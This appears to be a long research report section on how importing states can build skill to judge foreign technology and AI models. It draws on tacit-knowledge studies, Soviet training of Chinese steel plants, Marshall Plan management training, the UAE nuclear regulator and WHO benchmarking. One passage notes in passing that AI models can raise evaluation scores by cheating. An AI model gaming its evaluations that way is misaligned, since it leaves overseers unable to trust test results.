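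That trust turned out to be justified, but it would have looked much the same if the Russians had been wrong, and Collins notes that cheating would have been very easy. A member of the Glasgow group provided better evidence by repeating the measurement at Stanford, on American sapphire and with no Russian present. An Australian group also briefly reported an independent repetition using tungsten wire, so working beside the Russians may not have been the only way to learn. When an importing state sends staff to train with a developer, their trust in the developer's staff is a good reason to persist with the developer's methods but a poor reason to accept its safety claims.

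### What can be written down

Collins divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. Scientists can pass on all five in person, and some details of the sapphire work belong to more than one kind.

| Kind | Why the learner lacks it | In the sapphire work | Can somebody write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | How much air to pump out in trial runs | Yes, if the expert is willing |
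| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different details, so neither raises the one that matters | The length of the thread | Yes, once they notice |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, so somebody has to point or demonstrate | The right amount of grease | Only roughly |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without realising that it matters | Parts of the clamping and greasing | Yes, if somebody works out why it matters |
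| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Nothing passed on, because both groups already shared it | Philosophers disagree |

Iran's uranium centrifuges show how quickly unrecognised knowledge can become explicit. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) recounts that Iranian engineers had plenty of written information, but many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Eventually the engineers realised that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands and leaving traces of sweat on them. Finding this out probably took weeks, but now anybody can learn to avoid the problem from a one-sentence instruction to wear fabric gloves.

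### Can a state lose the skill?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the argument further, reasoning that if part of a technology exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they argued that after a long enough break in designing and building nuclear weapons, later generations would have the textbooks but not the skill, and would have to go through something like the original invention again. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament permanent.

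MacKenzie and Spinardi's full case, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), rests partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. These laboratories had enormous computer programs for simulating explosions, but the designers insisted that the programs were approximations and that it took experience to know when to distrust them. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write the knowledge down in a secret textbook but gave up. Many of the designers were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave them a reason to stress what the programs could not do. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but add that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

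MacKenzie's dates only partly support the obvious objection that later countries should have been able to copy the bomb faster than the Americans invented it. They support it only for hydrogen bombs.

| Country | From start of programme to first atomic test | From there to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 4 years | 4 years |
| Britain | 5 years | 5 years |
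| France | 5 years | 8 years |
| China | about 9 years | 3 years |

The Soviet Union took longer than the United States to build a bomb, even though a spy had supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American one. The task did not get easier for later countries. According to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, all the early weapons projects succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten later ones did. These difficulties may have had causes other than missing skill. Most of these countries had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, which took far more labour than designing the bomb, and the governments behind the later projects may have been weaker.

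The stronger objection is that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. According to Nature (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argue that the same is happening across the life sciences, as better communications spread skills that used to stay within a few laboratories. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme and makes early failures more likely, but will probably not stop it. That seems about right, and it is also a reasonable expectation for a state learning to evaluate AI.

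### How much of this applies to testing AI

The biggest difference is that code can be copied exactly. One British group built what looked like a perfect copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed and gave up. An evaluation team that cannot reproduce a result on an open-weight model can run the same software, such as AISI's Inspect, on the same weights and compare its logs with the original team's line by line. This should make concealed knowledge and mismatched salience much easier to deal with. The token limit in the electricity-company example is like the length of Checkhov's thread, because a team can get it badly wrong without suspecting that it matters, and then correct it after reading one paragraph.

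Elicitation is more like the rest of the sapphire work. Weak technique lowers the score, and a low score that repeats over several runs seems to reflect the model's real ability. The evaluator has to decide whether to accept it or spend another week changing the tools and prompts. The Glasgow group learned to make that kind of decision only by watching someone more skilled.

Evaluating AI is harder than measuring Q in one respect. A physicist can treat nearly every higher reading of Q as progress towards the true value, but an AI evaluator can't simply keep the highest score, because a model can also raise its score by cheating. Annotated transcripts of past cheating would help a beginner to recognise it, but probably less than going through new transcripts with an experienced evaluator.

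AI models also change faster than sapphire, which was the same material in 1999 as in 1979. Glasgow took about a year to get from the first visit to the first success, and that delay did little harm to the science. An AI model may no longer count as frontier after a year, so it matters a great deal how much skill carries over from one model to the next. The laser and sapphire studies don't show how much does.

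Collins wants scientists to publish how hard a result was to get: how many months and failed attempts the first success took, and how many runs a new sample needs now. Evaluators could include the same information in their reports with very little extra work. A team in another country whose first ten attempts had failed would then know whether to suspect its own technique or the published score.

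The nuclear cases suggest sending people abroad to learn the skills that can still be learned only by working with those who have them. Carrigan found that countries which succeeded in building weapons almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under civilian energy programmes, and brought them home to train others. South Africa, for instance, had five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An importing state could do the same with AI evaluators, but it would need a foreign institution willing to take them and jobs good enough to bring them back.

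## Soviet plants in China and American aid to Italian firms: equipment with and without training

The laser and sapphire studies cover too few laboratories to measure how much training helps. Two aid programmes of the 1950s allow a better estimate because both were disrupted partway through. In China, some steel plants got Soviet machines and training, some got only the machines, and some got neither. In Italy, an American budget cut determined which firms received the help they had applied for. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which something outside the control of similar organisations divides them into groups, roughly as a lottery would.

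### Three copies of one Soviet plant

Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, study the "156 Projects", industrial complexes that the Soviet Union helped China build, though the two governments eventually agreed on only 139. Twenty of the complexes made steel, and those 20 contained 304 plants designed as copies of 14 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union promised modern machines and experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught engineers science and planning, taught supervisors statistical quality control, and showed technicians how to run the machines.

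Almost all the Soviet machines and training arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment bound for China. The Soviet experts had to learn to use the new machines before they could teach anyone else. In the meantime, the Chinese plants opened with old domestic equipment. After the two governments quarrelled, the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries in July 1960. By then, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

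The steel complexes at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to have a copy of the Red October plant in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped new blast furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan. A team of Soviet experts arrived late, in 1958, because its translators were still learning Chinese. It had trained workers only at Baotou when the Sino-Soviet split forced it to go home. Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, visited in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same kind of furnace, workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

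The results could be misleading if planners sent the scarce machines and experts to the most promising plants. Giorcelli and Li argue that planners could not easily have done this, because Soviet factories had built the machines for particular plants and the translators had learned the vocabulary of particular projects.

### What the machines and the training added

Giorcelli and Li measured how each plant changed from the year before its transfer, then compared those changes across the three groups. If output rose from 100 to 130 at plants that received only machines and from 100 to 150 at plants that also received training, they would attribute the difference between 130 and 150 to the training. Anything that affected all the plants equally in the same year, such as a change in the official price of steel, would not change the result.

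In the five years before the transfers, output and productivity followed much the same trend in all three groups. If the trained plants had already been improving faster, the method would have given misleading results. The plants also had similar workforces, planned delivery dates and distances to coal.

Machines alone made no clear difference to steel output for two years, probably because the workers had trouble operating them. After seven years, plants with only machines were producing 12% more steel than plants with neither machines nor training, but the advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically detectable. Plants with both machines and training produced 7.9% more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40. Productivity, meaning output beyond what a plant's workers, equipment and materials would predict, followed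 a similar pattern.

Some of the gain came from simple changes in routine. The Soviet experts introduced systematic sampling, which cut the time to determine the chemistry of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could check a batch while they were still making it. Plants that received training scrapped less steel, and customers rejected less of what those plants delivered. They also did more planned maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns.

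Trained plants were also much better at replacing the Soviet equipment, which was out of date by the late 1960s. Twenty years after the transfer, they were 78 percentage points more likely than machines-only plants to use continuous casting, a newer way of solidifying steel. They adopted it while China was largely cut off from Western and Soviet suppliers. The Soviet training had encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories, and trained plants later opened schools for technicians.

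The knowledge spread to other plants. The complexes included 684 supporting plants that were not eligible for Soviet help. Those that traded with machines-only plants produced about 10% more than those that traded with plants that got nothing, but they were no more productive. Supporting plants linked to trained plants produced a further 20.3% more and were 19.2% more productive. Giorcelli and Li think the courses that trained plants ran for engineers from related plants could explain this.

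Counties with a project were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost that lead by 2010, according to a study by Stephan Heblich and others that Giorcelli and Li discuss. Both findings can be true, since a trained plant can stay ahead of an untrained one while the areas around both decline.

### Did the Chinese government pick the winners?

The government controlled supplies, prices and major investment, so it could have made the trained plants succeed by favoring them. Giorcelli and Li looked for signs of this in supplies, production quotas, loans and new roads, and found no systematic differences between the groups. Local officials near the trained plants were no more educated or experienced than officials elsewhere. The Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution also do not seem to have hit one group harder than another.

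These checks cover only what was recorded. Whoever sent the experts to Baotou before Tangshan may have thought Baotou more promising for a reason missing from the archives, and that reason would then account for some of the apparent effect of training. The similar planned arrival dates make this less likely but do not rule it out.

All 304 plants were still operating in 2000, so closures do not bias the comparison. The accuracy of the figures is a greater concern, because managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate. But Giorcelli and Li used internal industry reports that other steelmakers checked, and customers could notice if steel did not arrive. They add that after the Sino-Soviet split, the Chinese government had more reason to understate the benefits of Soviet help than to exaggerate them.

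### The American budget cut in Italy

The Italian programme was part of the Marshall Plan, the American aid scheme for post-war Europe. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Giorcelli (2019) used the programme to compare firms that had applied for the same help. Manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees in five regions could apply to send managers to the United States, to buy American machines with a cheap loan, or both. About 3,600 of the 6,065 eligible firms applied. In 1952, after the firms had applied, the United States cut the budget and limited the programme to one province in each region.

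A firm in the province of Vicenza that applied for a study trip got one, while a firm elsewhere in the same region that applied for the same trip did not. Comparing applicants only with other applicants matters because the firms that applied were already larger and more productive. Comparing participants with all other firms would have attributed that difference to the programme.

The Italian managers' trips to the United States lasted 8 to 12 weeks. They spent three days a week working beside their American counterparts and three more in classes and meetings, according to a draft of *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2016). They learned how to maintain machines, plan production, train workers and sell their products. American experts then visited the firms for three years to help the managers apply what they had learned.

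After 15 years, 90% of the firms that had sent managers were still in business, compared with 68% of those that had applied but lost their place. The firms that had sent managers also had higher sales, and their productivity advantage grew from 15% in the first year to 49.3% after 15 years. More than 90% of them adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them 15 years after the programme.

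Firms that received only machines gained gradually for about ten years, and then their advantage stopped growing. In *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, Giorcelli concludes that these firms ended up no better off than those outside the programme. That seems too strong, because their advantage stopped growing rather than disappearing. The machines also appear to have helped firms survive. In the appendix to the published paper, Giorcelli estimates that machines cut a firm's risk of closing at any given time by about 59%, management training by 71% and the two together by 84%.

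Training and machines worked better together. Giorcelli writes in ProMarket that after 15 years, firms with both had gained 12.1% more productivity than the two separate effects combined.

According to the draft, the Italian firms that received only machines could still send engineers and technicians to America for four to seven weeks to learn how to use them. The Italian case therefore compares learning to operate a machine with learning to run a firm, both of which Soviet experts had taught in China. In Italy, learning to run a firm had the more lasting effect.

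### How far to trust the Italian result

The productivity figures cover only surviving firms, which were 90 of every 100 trained firms and 68 of every 100 untrained ones. If the weakest firms closed first, the untrained survivors were unusually strong, and the study understates the benefit of training. But the extra trained survivors could also have been unusually good firms, in which case the study overstates it.

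A standard check is to remove the 22 extra survivors from the trained group, first assuming that they were the best 22 and then that they were the worst, which gives a lower and an upper limit on the effect. Giorcelli ran such a check in the draft, and the limits were far apart but the pattern held. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the figure of 49.3%.

The choice of provinces is another possible weakness, since only five took part and good luck in one or two could affect the average. American officials said they had looked for provinces typical of their regions. Giorcelli found no significant differences between the chosen provinces and the others in population, war damage, strikes or earlier aid, and applicants in the chosen provinces had not been growing faster before 1952. But with only five chosen provinces, the tests between provinces could miss a moderate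 difference.

Giorcelli also measured productivity by revenue, so a firm that could charge higher prices would look more productive. Adjusting for this makes the draft's estimates smaller, but they follow the same pattern. The Chinese figures don't have this problem because they are based on tonnes of steel.

Other evidence suggests that the benefits of training can fade or fail to appear. Bianchi and Giorcelli studied the American wartime training scheme on which the Italian courses drew. They found that trained firms' sales gains peaked at 21.7% after eight years and fell to 16% after ten. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, a comment on that study, reproduces its main findings. Mariani (2024) found that adding training to more recent investment incentives in Italy temporarily lowered the value firms produced and the wages they paid. The results presumably depend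 a good deal on what the training teaches and how long it lasts.

### Why the skill stayed inside the Italian firms

Italian firms that had not taken part learned very little from those that had. They may not have known about the new methods, or how to use them without help, and the trained firms had no reason to explain them to competitors. Managers also rarely changed jobs. Fifteen years later, 88% of those who had gone to America were still at the same firm.

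That kept the skill from spreading, but it also helped firms keep what they had learned. A loss of 12% over 15 years is less than 1% a year. If 15% of an AI evaluation team left every year, the lower of the two rates in the earlier staffing example, only about 9 of every 100 people trained would remain after 15 years. A state evaluator with normal turnover should not expect one round of training to last as it did in Italy. It would need to train successors itself, as some of the Chinese plants did.

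Firms that did not apply for help were smaller and less productive on average than those that did. Among the firms that took part, training helped the less productive ones most, while machines alone mainly helped firms that were already doing well. If states behave similarly, free software and computing time will mostly benefit those that can already test models, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. The weakest states would gain more from training but may not apply for it.

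### Learning to produce and learning to judge

For an importing state, the nearest equivalent to a machines-only plant is an office that has testing software, computers and access to a model, but no staff who have worked with experienced evaluators. The two studies give good reason to expect that office to fall behind as models change. They also give some idea of how much training it might need. The Soviet experts planned to stay for three years, the Americans followed up their courses for three years, and neither study tested anything like a two-day workshop.

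The Chinese plants whose staff had Soviet training kept improving after the Soviets left, which is encouraging for a state that fears losing foreign help. But those plants still had their Soviet furnaces. If a developer withdraws a closed model, evaluators have nothing to practise on unless they can switch to an open-weight one.

The larger difference is that neither group of trainees had the job of deciding whether its foreign supplier's claims were true. Chinese engineers learned to test their own steel, and Italian managers learned to run their own firms. After 1978, the trained Chinese plants bought less Western equipment to replace what they had and more to add to it. This might mean that they had become better buyers, but they also had newer machines and less to replace.

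The Soviet Union in the 1950s also wanted the Chinese plants it trained to succeed, as the United States did the Italian firms, because each benefited from the other country's productivity. An AI developer may gladly teach a foreign government to use its model and run its standard tests, which would bring the government to level 2. It has less reason to teach officials how to find faults that could lose it a contract. These studies show that the benefits of training can outlast those of equipment, but they do not show that a buyer can learn to judge its supplier.

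Researchers could test that directly by giving several government teams the same software and an open-weight model with deliberately hidden faults, training half the teams, and counting how many faults each team finds in a different model two years later.

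## The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator and its imported reactors

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had to learn to judge what its supplier was selling, which the steelworkers in China and the managers in Italy did not have to do. In December 2009 it chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four nuclear reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The country had no nuclear industry, and its safety regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), was three months old. FANR licensed the construction of the first two reactors in July 2012 and the operation of the first in February 2020.

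The law that created FANR also barred anyone from building or running a reactor without its licence. The applicant was the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state company that owns the plant, although most of the technical evidence came from Korea. FANR could demand documents, inspect factories and refuse permission, so it had legal power and access almost from its first day, but it still needed people who could use them.

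In December 2011, halfway through the first review, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent 13 experts to examine how FANR worked. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) describes in detail how FANR divided the work.

### What FANR checked and what it borrowed

The Barakah reactors are APR-1400s, a Korean design, and were modelled on Shin Kori 3 and 4, a pair already under construction in South Korea. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which reviews reactor safety there, had approved the preliminary safety report for that design in 2008. KINS gave FANR its evaluation, and FANR went through ENEC's application section by section, deciding where it could use the Korean findings. Using another regulator's assessment this way is called reliance, and medicines regulators do it too.

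FANR adopted a Korean finding only if the section met five conditions. ENEC's documents had to be complete, the Korean requirements had to satisfy FANR's own, and KINS had to have explained its technical reasoning clearly. Neither the plant's design nor its operation could differ from the Korean plant's in a way that significantly affected safety. FANR independently reviewed all other sections, along with any part that involved important new technology, contributed heavily to the plant's overall risk or depended on local conditions. About 60% of the sections qualified for reliance, and the rest got a full review.

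Relying on KINS still took a lot of work. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, FANR sent ENEC 1,600 requests for information about its 9,000-page safety report, and sent KINS another 1,100. FANR's reviewers could ask the Koreans why they had accepted a particular section. FANR was still judging others' results, which is level 1 on the scale used for AI evaluation, but it did so far more thoroughly than it could have by reading a published report.

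Some local conditions were easy to spot. The Gulf is warmer than the seas around Korea, so the plant needed a larger condenser. It also needed extra air filters because of sandstorms. The local grid runs at 50 cycles a second instead of 60, which changed the speed of the turbine. The UAE also required the buildings to withstand being hit by a large airliner, so the designers thickened the walls.

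Three months after ENEC applied, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. FANR ordered ENEC to reassess the design using European regulators' "stress test". ENEC promised waterproof doors, longer-lasting batteries and ways to inject cooling water from outside. *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE* (Viktorsson, 2012), a presentation by FANR's deputy head, lists these changes as similar to those at the Korean plant. The Koreans might therefore have offered most of them without FANR's order.

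FANR granted the construction licence before all its questions were resolved. It had found missing information, inconsistent data and poorly validated computer programs in ENEC's analysis of severe accidents. The Korean plant's data on how some equipment would behave in an earthquake were also not good enough. ENEC had to supply more evidence during construction. Regulators often license reactors in stages, but refusing a design becomes much more expensive once the builder has poured the concrete.

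### Hired experience

FANR hired three groups of consultants to do half of the construction review, about 18 person-years of work. The groups included organisations that advise the nuclear regulators of the United States, France, Germany and Finland. The consultants drafted the evaluation of each section, and FANR's staff checked the drafts and made the decisions.

This arrangement is safe only if the staff can recognise a bad draft. The IAEA team was satisfied that they could, largely because FANR's senior staff were experienced regulators from abroad. Emiratis made up 53% of the workforce, but most held entry-level jobs and had a science degree but no relevant experience. Most of the expertise used to judge the Korean design in 2011 was foreign, both within FANR and among its contractors.

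The theory of absorptive capacity does not easily explain this case. FANR inherited some radiation-protection staff but had no reactor experience of its own, yet it was running a credible review within about two years. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that hiring could work so quickly, but FANR's newcomers had little to learn about their employer because they were writing its procedures. They based many of these procedures on American ones, and Korean rules also resembled American rules. An AI evaluator who joins a long-established ministry would probably find it harder to settle in.

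### Replacing the foreigners

The IAEA team called the high proportion of foreigners at FANR a vulnerability and warned the regulator against depending on a few key people. FANR has since replaced many of the foreigners. Its staff numbers for 2018 come from Emirates 24/7, those for 2022 from TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*, those for about the start of 2025 from Rasheed's *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, and the latest from Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

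| | Total staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 128 | 53% | 68 | 60 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 159 | 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 184 | 64 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | 76% | 193 | 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 194 | 51 |

These totals include people who license equipment such as hospital X-ray machines. In 2011, only 27 of the 128 worked in the nuclear safety department.

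The figures also allow a rough guess at turnover. FANR recruited 22 Emiratis in 2022. If it recruited the same number in each of the previous three years, 88 joined between the end of 2018 and the end of 2022. The number of Emirati staff rose by only 25, so about 63 must have left, or 9% a year. With 30 recruits a year, the rate would be about 14%. Both rates are below the 15% in the better case of the earlier staffing example, but they don't show whether the people who left were the ones FANR most needed to keep.

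One reason may be how the UAE paid for their education. In 2011 it was supporting 166 students at home and abroad, who had to work for either FANR or ENEC for five years after graduating. The two offered comparable terms, so the regulator did not have to compete with a richer employer for the same graduates. FANR paired its young Emirati engineers with experienced mentors. Later recruits took a one-year course. Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme* reports that seven people in one group completed it. Inspector candidates took two weeks of technical training and three days of legal training, then had to satisfy a committee that they had enough practical experience.

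FANR had 12 inspectors in late 2012 and had qualified more than 90 by early 2026. World Nuclear News' *Fourth Barakah unit receives operating licence* reports that 90% of the team that reviewed the fourth reactor's application were Emirati. That is a big change from 2011, but the team was reviewing a design that FANR had already examined three times. The periodic safety review of the first reactor, which FANR was assessing in February 2026, is a harder test. It covers how the plant is ageing and how its staff treat safety, which FANR can't judge from a Korean document from 2008.

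### Five years to an operating licence

ENEC applied in March 2015 to operate the first two reactors and had hoped to start the first in 2017. FANR took almost five years to license that reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*, the review involved a 14,000-page application, more than 185 inspections and about 2,000 further requests for information.

FANR could rely least on Korean work when it reviewed the plant's security, because KEPCO had not designed the system of fences, guards and alarms. According to *Nuclear Security* (Al Saadi and Winter, 2019), a paper by two FANR staff, FANR asked more than 150 questions about security alone. In May 2017 it rejected ENEC's first assessment of how well the plant would resist attackers, because the document lacked the information needed even to begin a review. It accepted the computer security manual only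 after six revisions. FANR had taken most of its criteria for these judgements from American guides, but it was applying them to a system that no foreign regulator had reviewed for it.

It is less clear how much of the delay FANR caused. ENEC said the plant's operators needed more time to prepare, and Arab News' *UAE regulator in final stages of issuing licence for nuclear plant* attributes repeated delays to the difficulty of training enough local staff. The operating company was therefore not ready to start, regardless of FANR's view. Still, the IAEA team had asked in 2011 how people would react if FANR held up a project the government badly wanted, and FANR did withhold the licence for years after the planned opening.

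FANR's inspections had limits too. In 2018 ENEC announced that the concrete in two of the reactor buildings contained empty spaces. According to ENEC (2019), KEPCO, the builder, detected them, and ENEC confirmed them and then notified FANR. The regulator therefore learned of a serious construction fault from the companies it regulated. The system worked as intended, because the law makes the owner responsible for finding faults, but it would have failed if KEPCO had not reported what it found.

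### Forged certificates in South Korea

In November 2012, four months after FANR issued the construction licence, a South Korean forgery scandal raised doubts about the Korean checks that FANR relied on. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates, covering 7,682 reactor parts, since 2003. The forgeries had gone undetected for nine years in one of the world's more experienced nuclear industries, and South Korea shut two reactors.

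FANR happened to have inspectors in South Korea, and they questioned KEPCO. FANR also got information from ENEC and asked KINS for an update. It first judged that the affair had minimal relevance to Barakah. FANR responded quickly, but its information came from the seller, the buyer and the seller's regulator, all of which had reasons to hope the problem was small.

The scandal grew in 2013, when the Korean authorities discovered forged test reports for safety-related control cables. This time the affected plants included Shin Kori 3, the reactor on which Barakah was modelled. The energy newsletter MEES reports that the scandal delayed Shin Kori 3's start-up from 2013 to December 2016, and that FANR could not license Barakah until its operators had spent enough time watching the Korean reactor run. A failure in the exporter's checks thus also delayed the importer's reactor, even without any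 evidence of a forged part at Barakah.

The forgeries did not discredit the design review that FANR had borrowed, because KINS could be right that a cable of a certain quality would survive an accident even if a supplier delivered a worse one. Hobbs, Naser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* that fraudulent parts can enter at the factory, through a trader or at the final customer, so checking the main contractor is not enough. By October 2012 FANR had already recorded 19 findings against suppliers that year, more than against ENEC or the building site, though it judged most of its findings minor. But its inspection teams sometimes included people from KINS, so these checks were not fully separate from Korea's.

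By 2017 FANR had carried out 112 inspections and made 358 findings. In a presentation that year, FANR (2017) gave "Trust, but verify!" as its first objective and warned against taking the quality of suppliers' work for granted. It also said it had found cooperation with the exporter's regulator valuable. Both lessons seem right, because KINS could explain the design better than anyone else outside KEPCO but could not vouch for every part.

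### What the IAEA's reviewers found

The 2011 mission followed an IAEA review of the country's nuclear infrastructure that January, and the IAEA returned in 2015 and 2018. The 2011 mission team thought FANR's review was well organised and its staffing adequate if consultants were counted. But it found that FANR had no clear procedure for judging the consultants who helped with inspections, and had approved a hospital radiation machine without first inspecting the site. The team also saw KINS apparently doing work for ENEC and told FANR to watch for conflicts of interest.

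The mission also had a possible conflict of interest. One of its 13 experts worked for KINS, whose review FANR was using, and another worked for the American regulator, whose rules FANR had borrowed. There is no evidence that either was lenient, and the team did criticise FANR's relationship with KINS. But there are few experts in reactor regulation, so an importing state that wants independent reviewers may find that many of the candidates work for the exporter.

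When the reviewers returned, IAEA (2015) reported that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings from 2011. The 2011 report warns that the number of recommendations does not measure a regulator's quality, so the 90% completion rate is not a score of its performance. The unfinished items included a national policy on radioactive waste, which the team had wanted "in the shortest timeframe". IAEA (2018) still called for the UAE to approve its waste arrangements and found that the plant's operator had more to do before it was ready to start.

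Reviewers on these missions spend a week or two comparing laws, procedures and staffing with international standards. They can judge whether a regulator makes decisions in a sensible way, but they do not repeat its calculations to check that the decisions are correct.

Barakah's record doesn't show whether the regulator is good either, because a good regulator and a poor one would probably have the same record so far. By early 2026 the four reactors had been in commercial operation for fewer than 20 reactor-years in total. Even if each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, which would be alarmingly high for a modern plant, the chance of no severe accident in 20 reactor-years would be 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

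### Did judging a reactor require learning to design one?

South Korea had taken a longer route. It bought its first reactors from foreign companies in the 1970s. In 1987 it ordered two more from Combustion Engineering, an American company, under a contract that included the transfer of design technology. Korean engineers went to the United States to work on the design with the company, and the APR-1400 descends from its reactors. KINS began as a safety centre inside the state's atomic research institute and became a separate body in 1990. South Korea won its first export order for a nuclear power plant, from the UAE, 22 years after the 1987 contract.

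FANR was able to review a reactor design, find gaps in the evidence and demand changes, even though the UAE had not learned to design reactors. It relied on people who had trained in countries that design reactors or have regulated them for decades. A state can do without decades of its own experience if people who have that experience are willing to be hired. If the design had been completely new, with no earlier Korean or American review, FANR would have had to do the 60% of the work that it took from KINS, and the Barakah review doesn't show whether it could have.

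South Korea could design reactors, but that did not make it good at everything a regulator has to do. Its engineers understood the APR-1400 better than anyone at FANR did, yet they missed forged certificates for nine years. Catching a forgery takes a suspicious inspector, access to the supplier's records and sometimes a new test of the part. An importing state could learn to do this without being able to design a reactor or train a frontier model.

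### What is different about AI

Reactor designs change slowly enough for a regulator to learn as it goes. The Korean review of 2008 was still useful to FANR in 2011, and licensing the first Barakah reactor helped FANR license the other three. In AI, several generations of models would be released during a five-year review, and a new generation would arrive during a one-year training course.

FANR also had more leverage than most governments that import AI. Nobody could start up the plant without its licence, and ENEC could not get the licence without thousands of pages of evidence from the Koreans. A government that buys access to a closed model usually receives much less evidence, and few have the European Union's legal powers to ask for more. KEPCO could hardly abandon a half-built power station, whereas an AI developer can withdraw its product from a small market in a day.

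There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA's missions. The NAAIMES network publishes guidance but does not send a team to check whether a member's institute can run a test well.

FANR's method of sorting does carry over. A state worried about attacks on its electricity company could accept a foreign institute's score for general hacking ability if the institute had tested the same version of the model and disclosed its tools and token limit. The state could then concentrate on its own network, its own languages and whatever seemed riskiest. However, FANR could ask KINS 1,100 questions about how it had reached its conclusions. A state that has only the published summary of a foreign test has much less information, and should accept far fewer than 60% of the sections on trust.

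## Medicines regulators in poorer states: graded capability and shared reviews

Medicines regulators in poorer states have to judge many products with few staff and small budgets, whereas FANR had one reactor design to judge and enough money to hire experienced foreigners. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades these medicines regulators on a published scale, and some of them now share the work of reviewing medicines.

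### How WHO grades a regulator

*Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building* lists the nine functions that WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool covers. One is the national regulatory system as a whole, including its laws and organisation. The other eight are specific jobs: approving products, monitoring side effects, checking what is on the market, licensing businesses, inspecting factories, testing samples, overseeing clinical trials and releasing batches of vaccine.

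The tool divides these functions into 268 sub-indicators, each with a fact sheet telling assessors what evidence to look at. *Assessing operational readiness*, a study of how Zimbabwe regulates medical devices, explains the scoring. An agency gets nothing for a sub-indicator if it has no evidence of doing the work, 25% if it has started, 75% if it does the work fully but has only recently begun to, and full marks if it has done so consistently over time. The part on clinical trials has 30 sub-indicators, according to *Leveraging WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool to strengthen capacity in clinical trials oversight*. An agency with full marks on 20 of them, 75% on six and 25% on four would score

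(20 + 6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25) / 30 = 85%

Each sub-indicator also belongs to a maturity level, so it matters which ones an agency is missing as well as how many. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) shows where the 47 states in its African Region stood in July 2025, with no data for two of them.

| WHO maturity level | Meaning | States in the African Region |
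|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 37 |
| 2 | The system is evolving and partly performs essential functions | 1 |
| 3 | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated | 7 |
| 4 | The system is advanced and keeps improving | 0 |

Ethiopia and Mozambique have since reached level 3. With Egypt, which WHO counts in another region, that makes ten African countries.

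By the end of 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had reached at least level 3 or an equivalent status, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Only 19 had reached level 3 or 4 through formal benchmarking, and most of the others were rich countries on a separate WHO list of trusted regulators. Kazakhstan and Mozambique raised the benchmarked total to at least 21 in 2026. Progress at the bottom of the scale has been slow. Between October 2018 and April 2022, the number of states at level 1 fell from 100 to 98, and the number at level 2 fell from 44 to 40.

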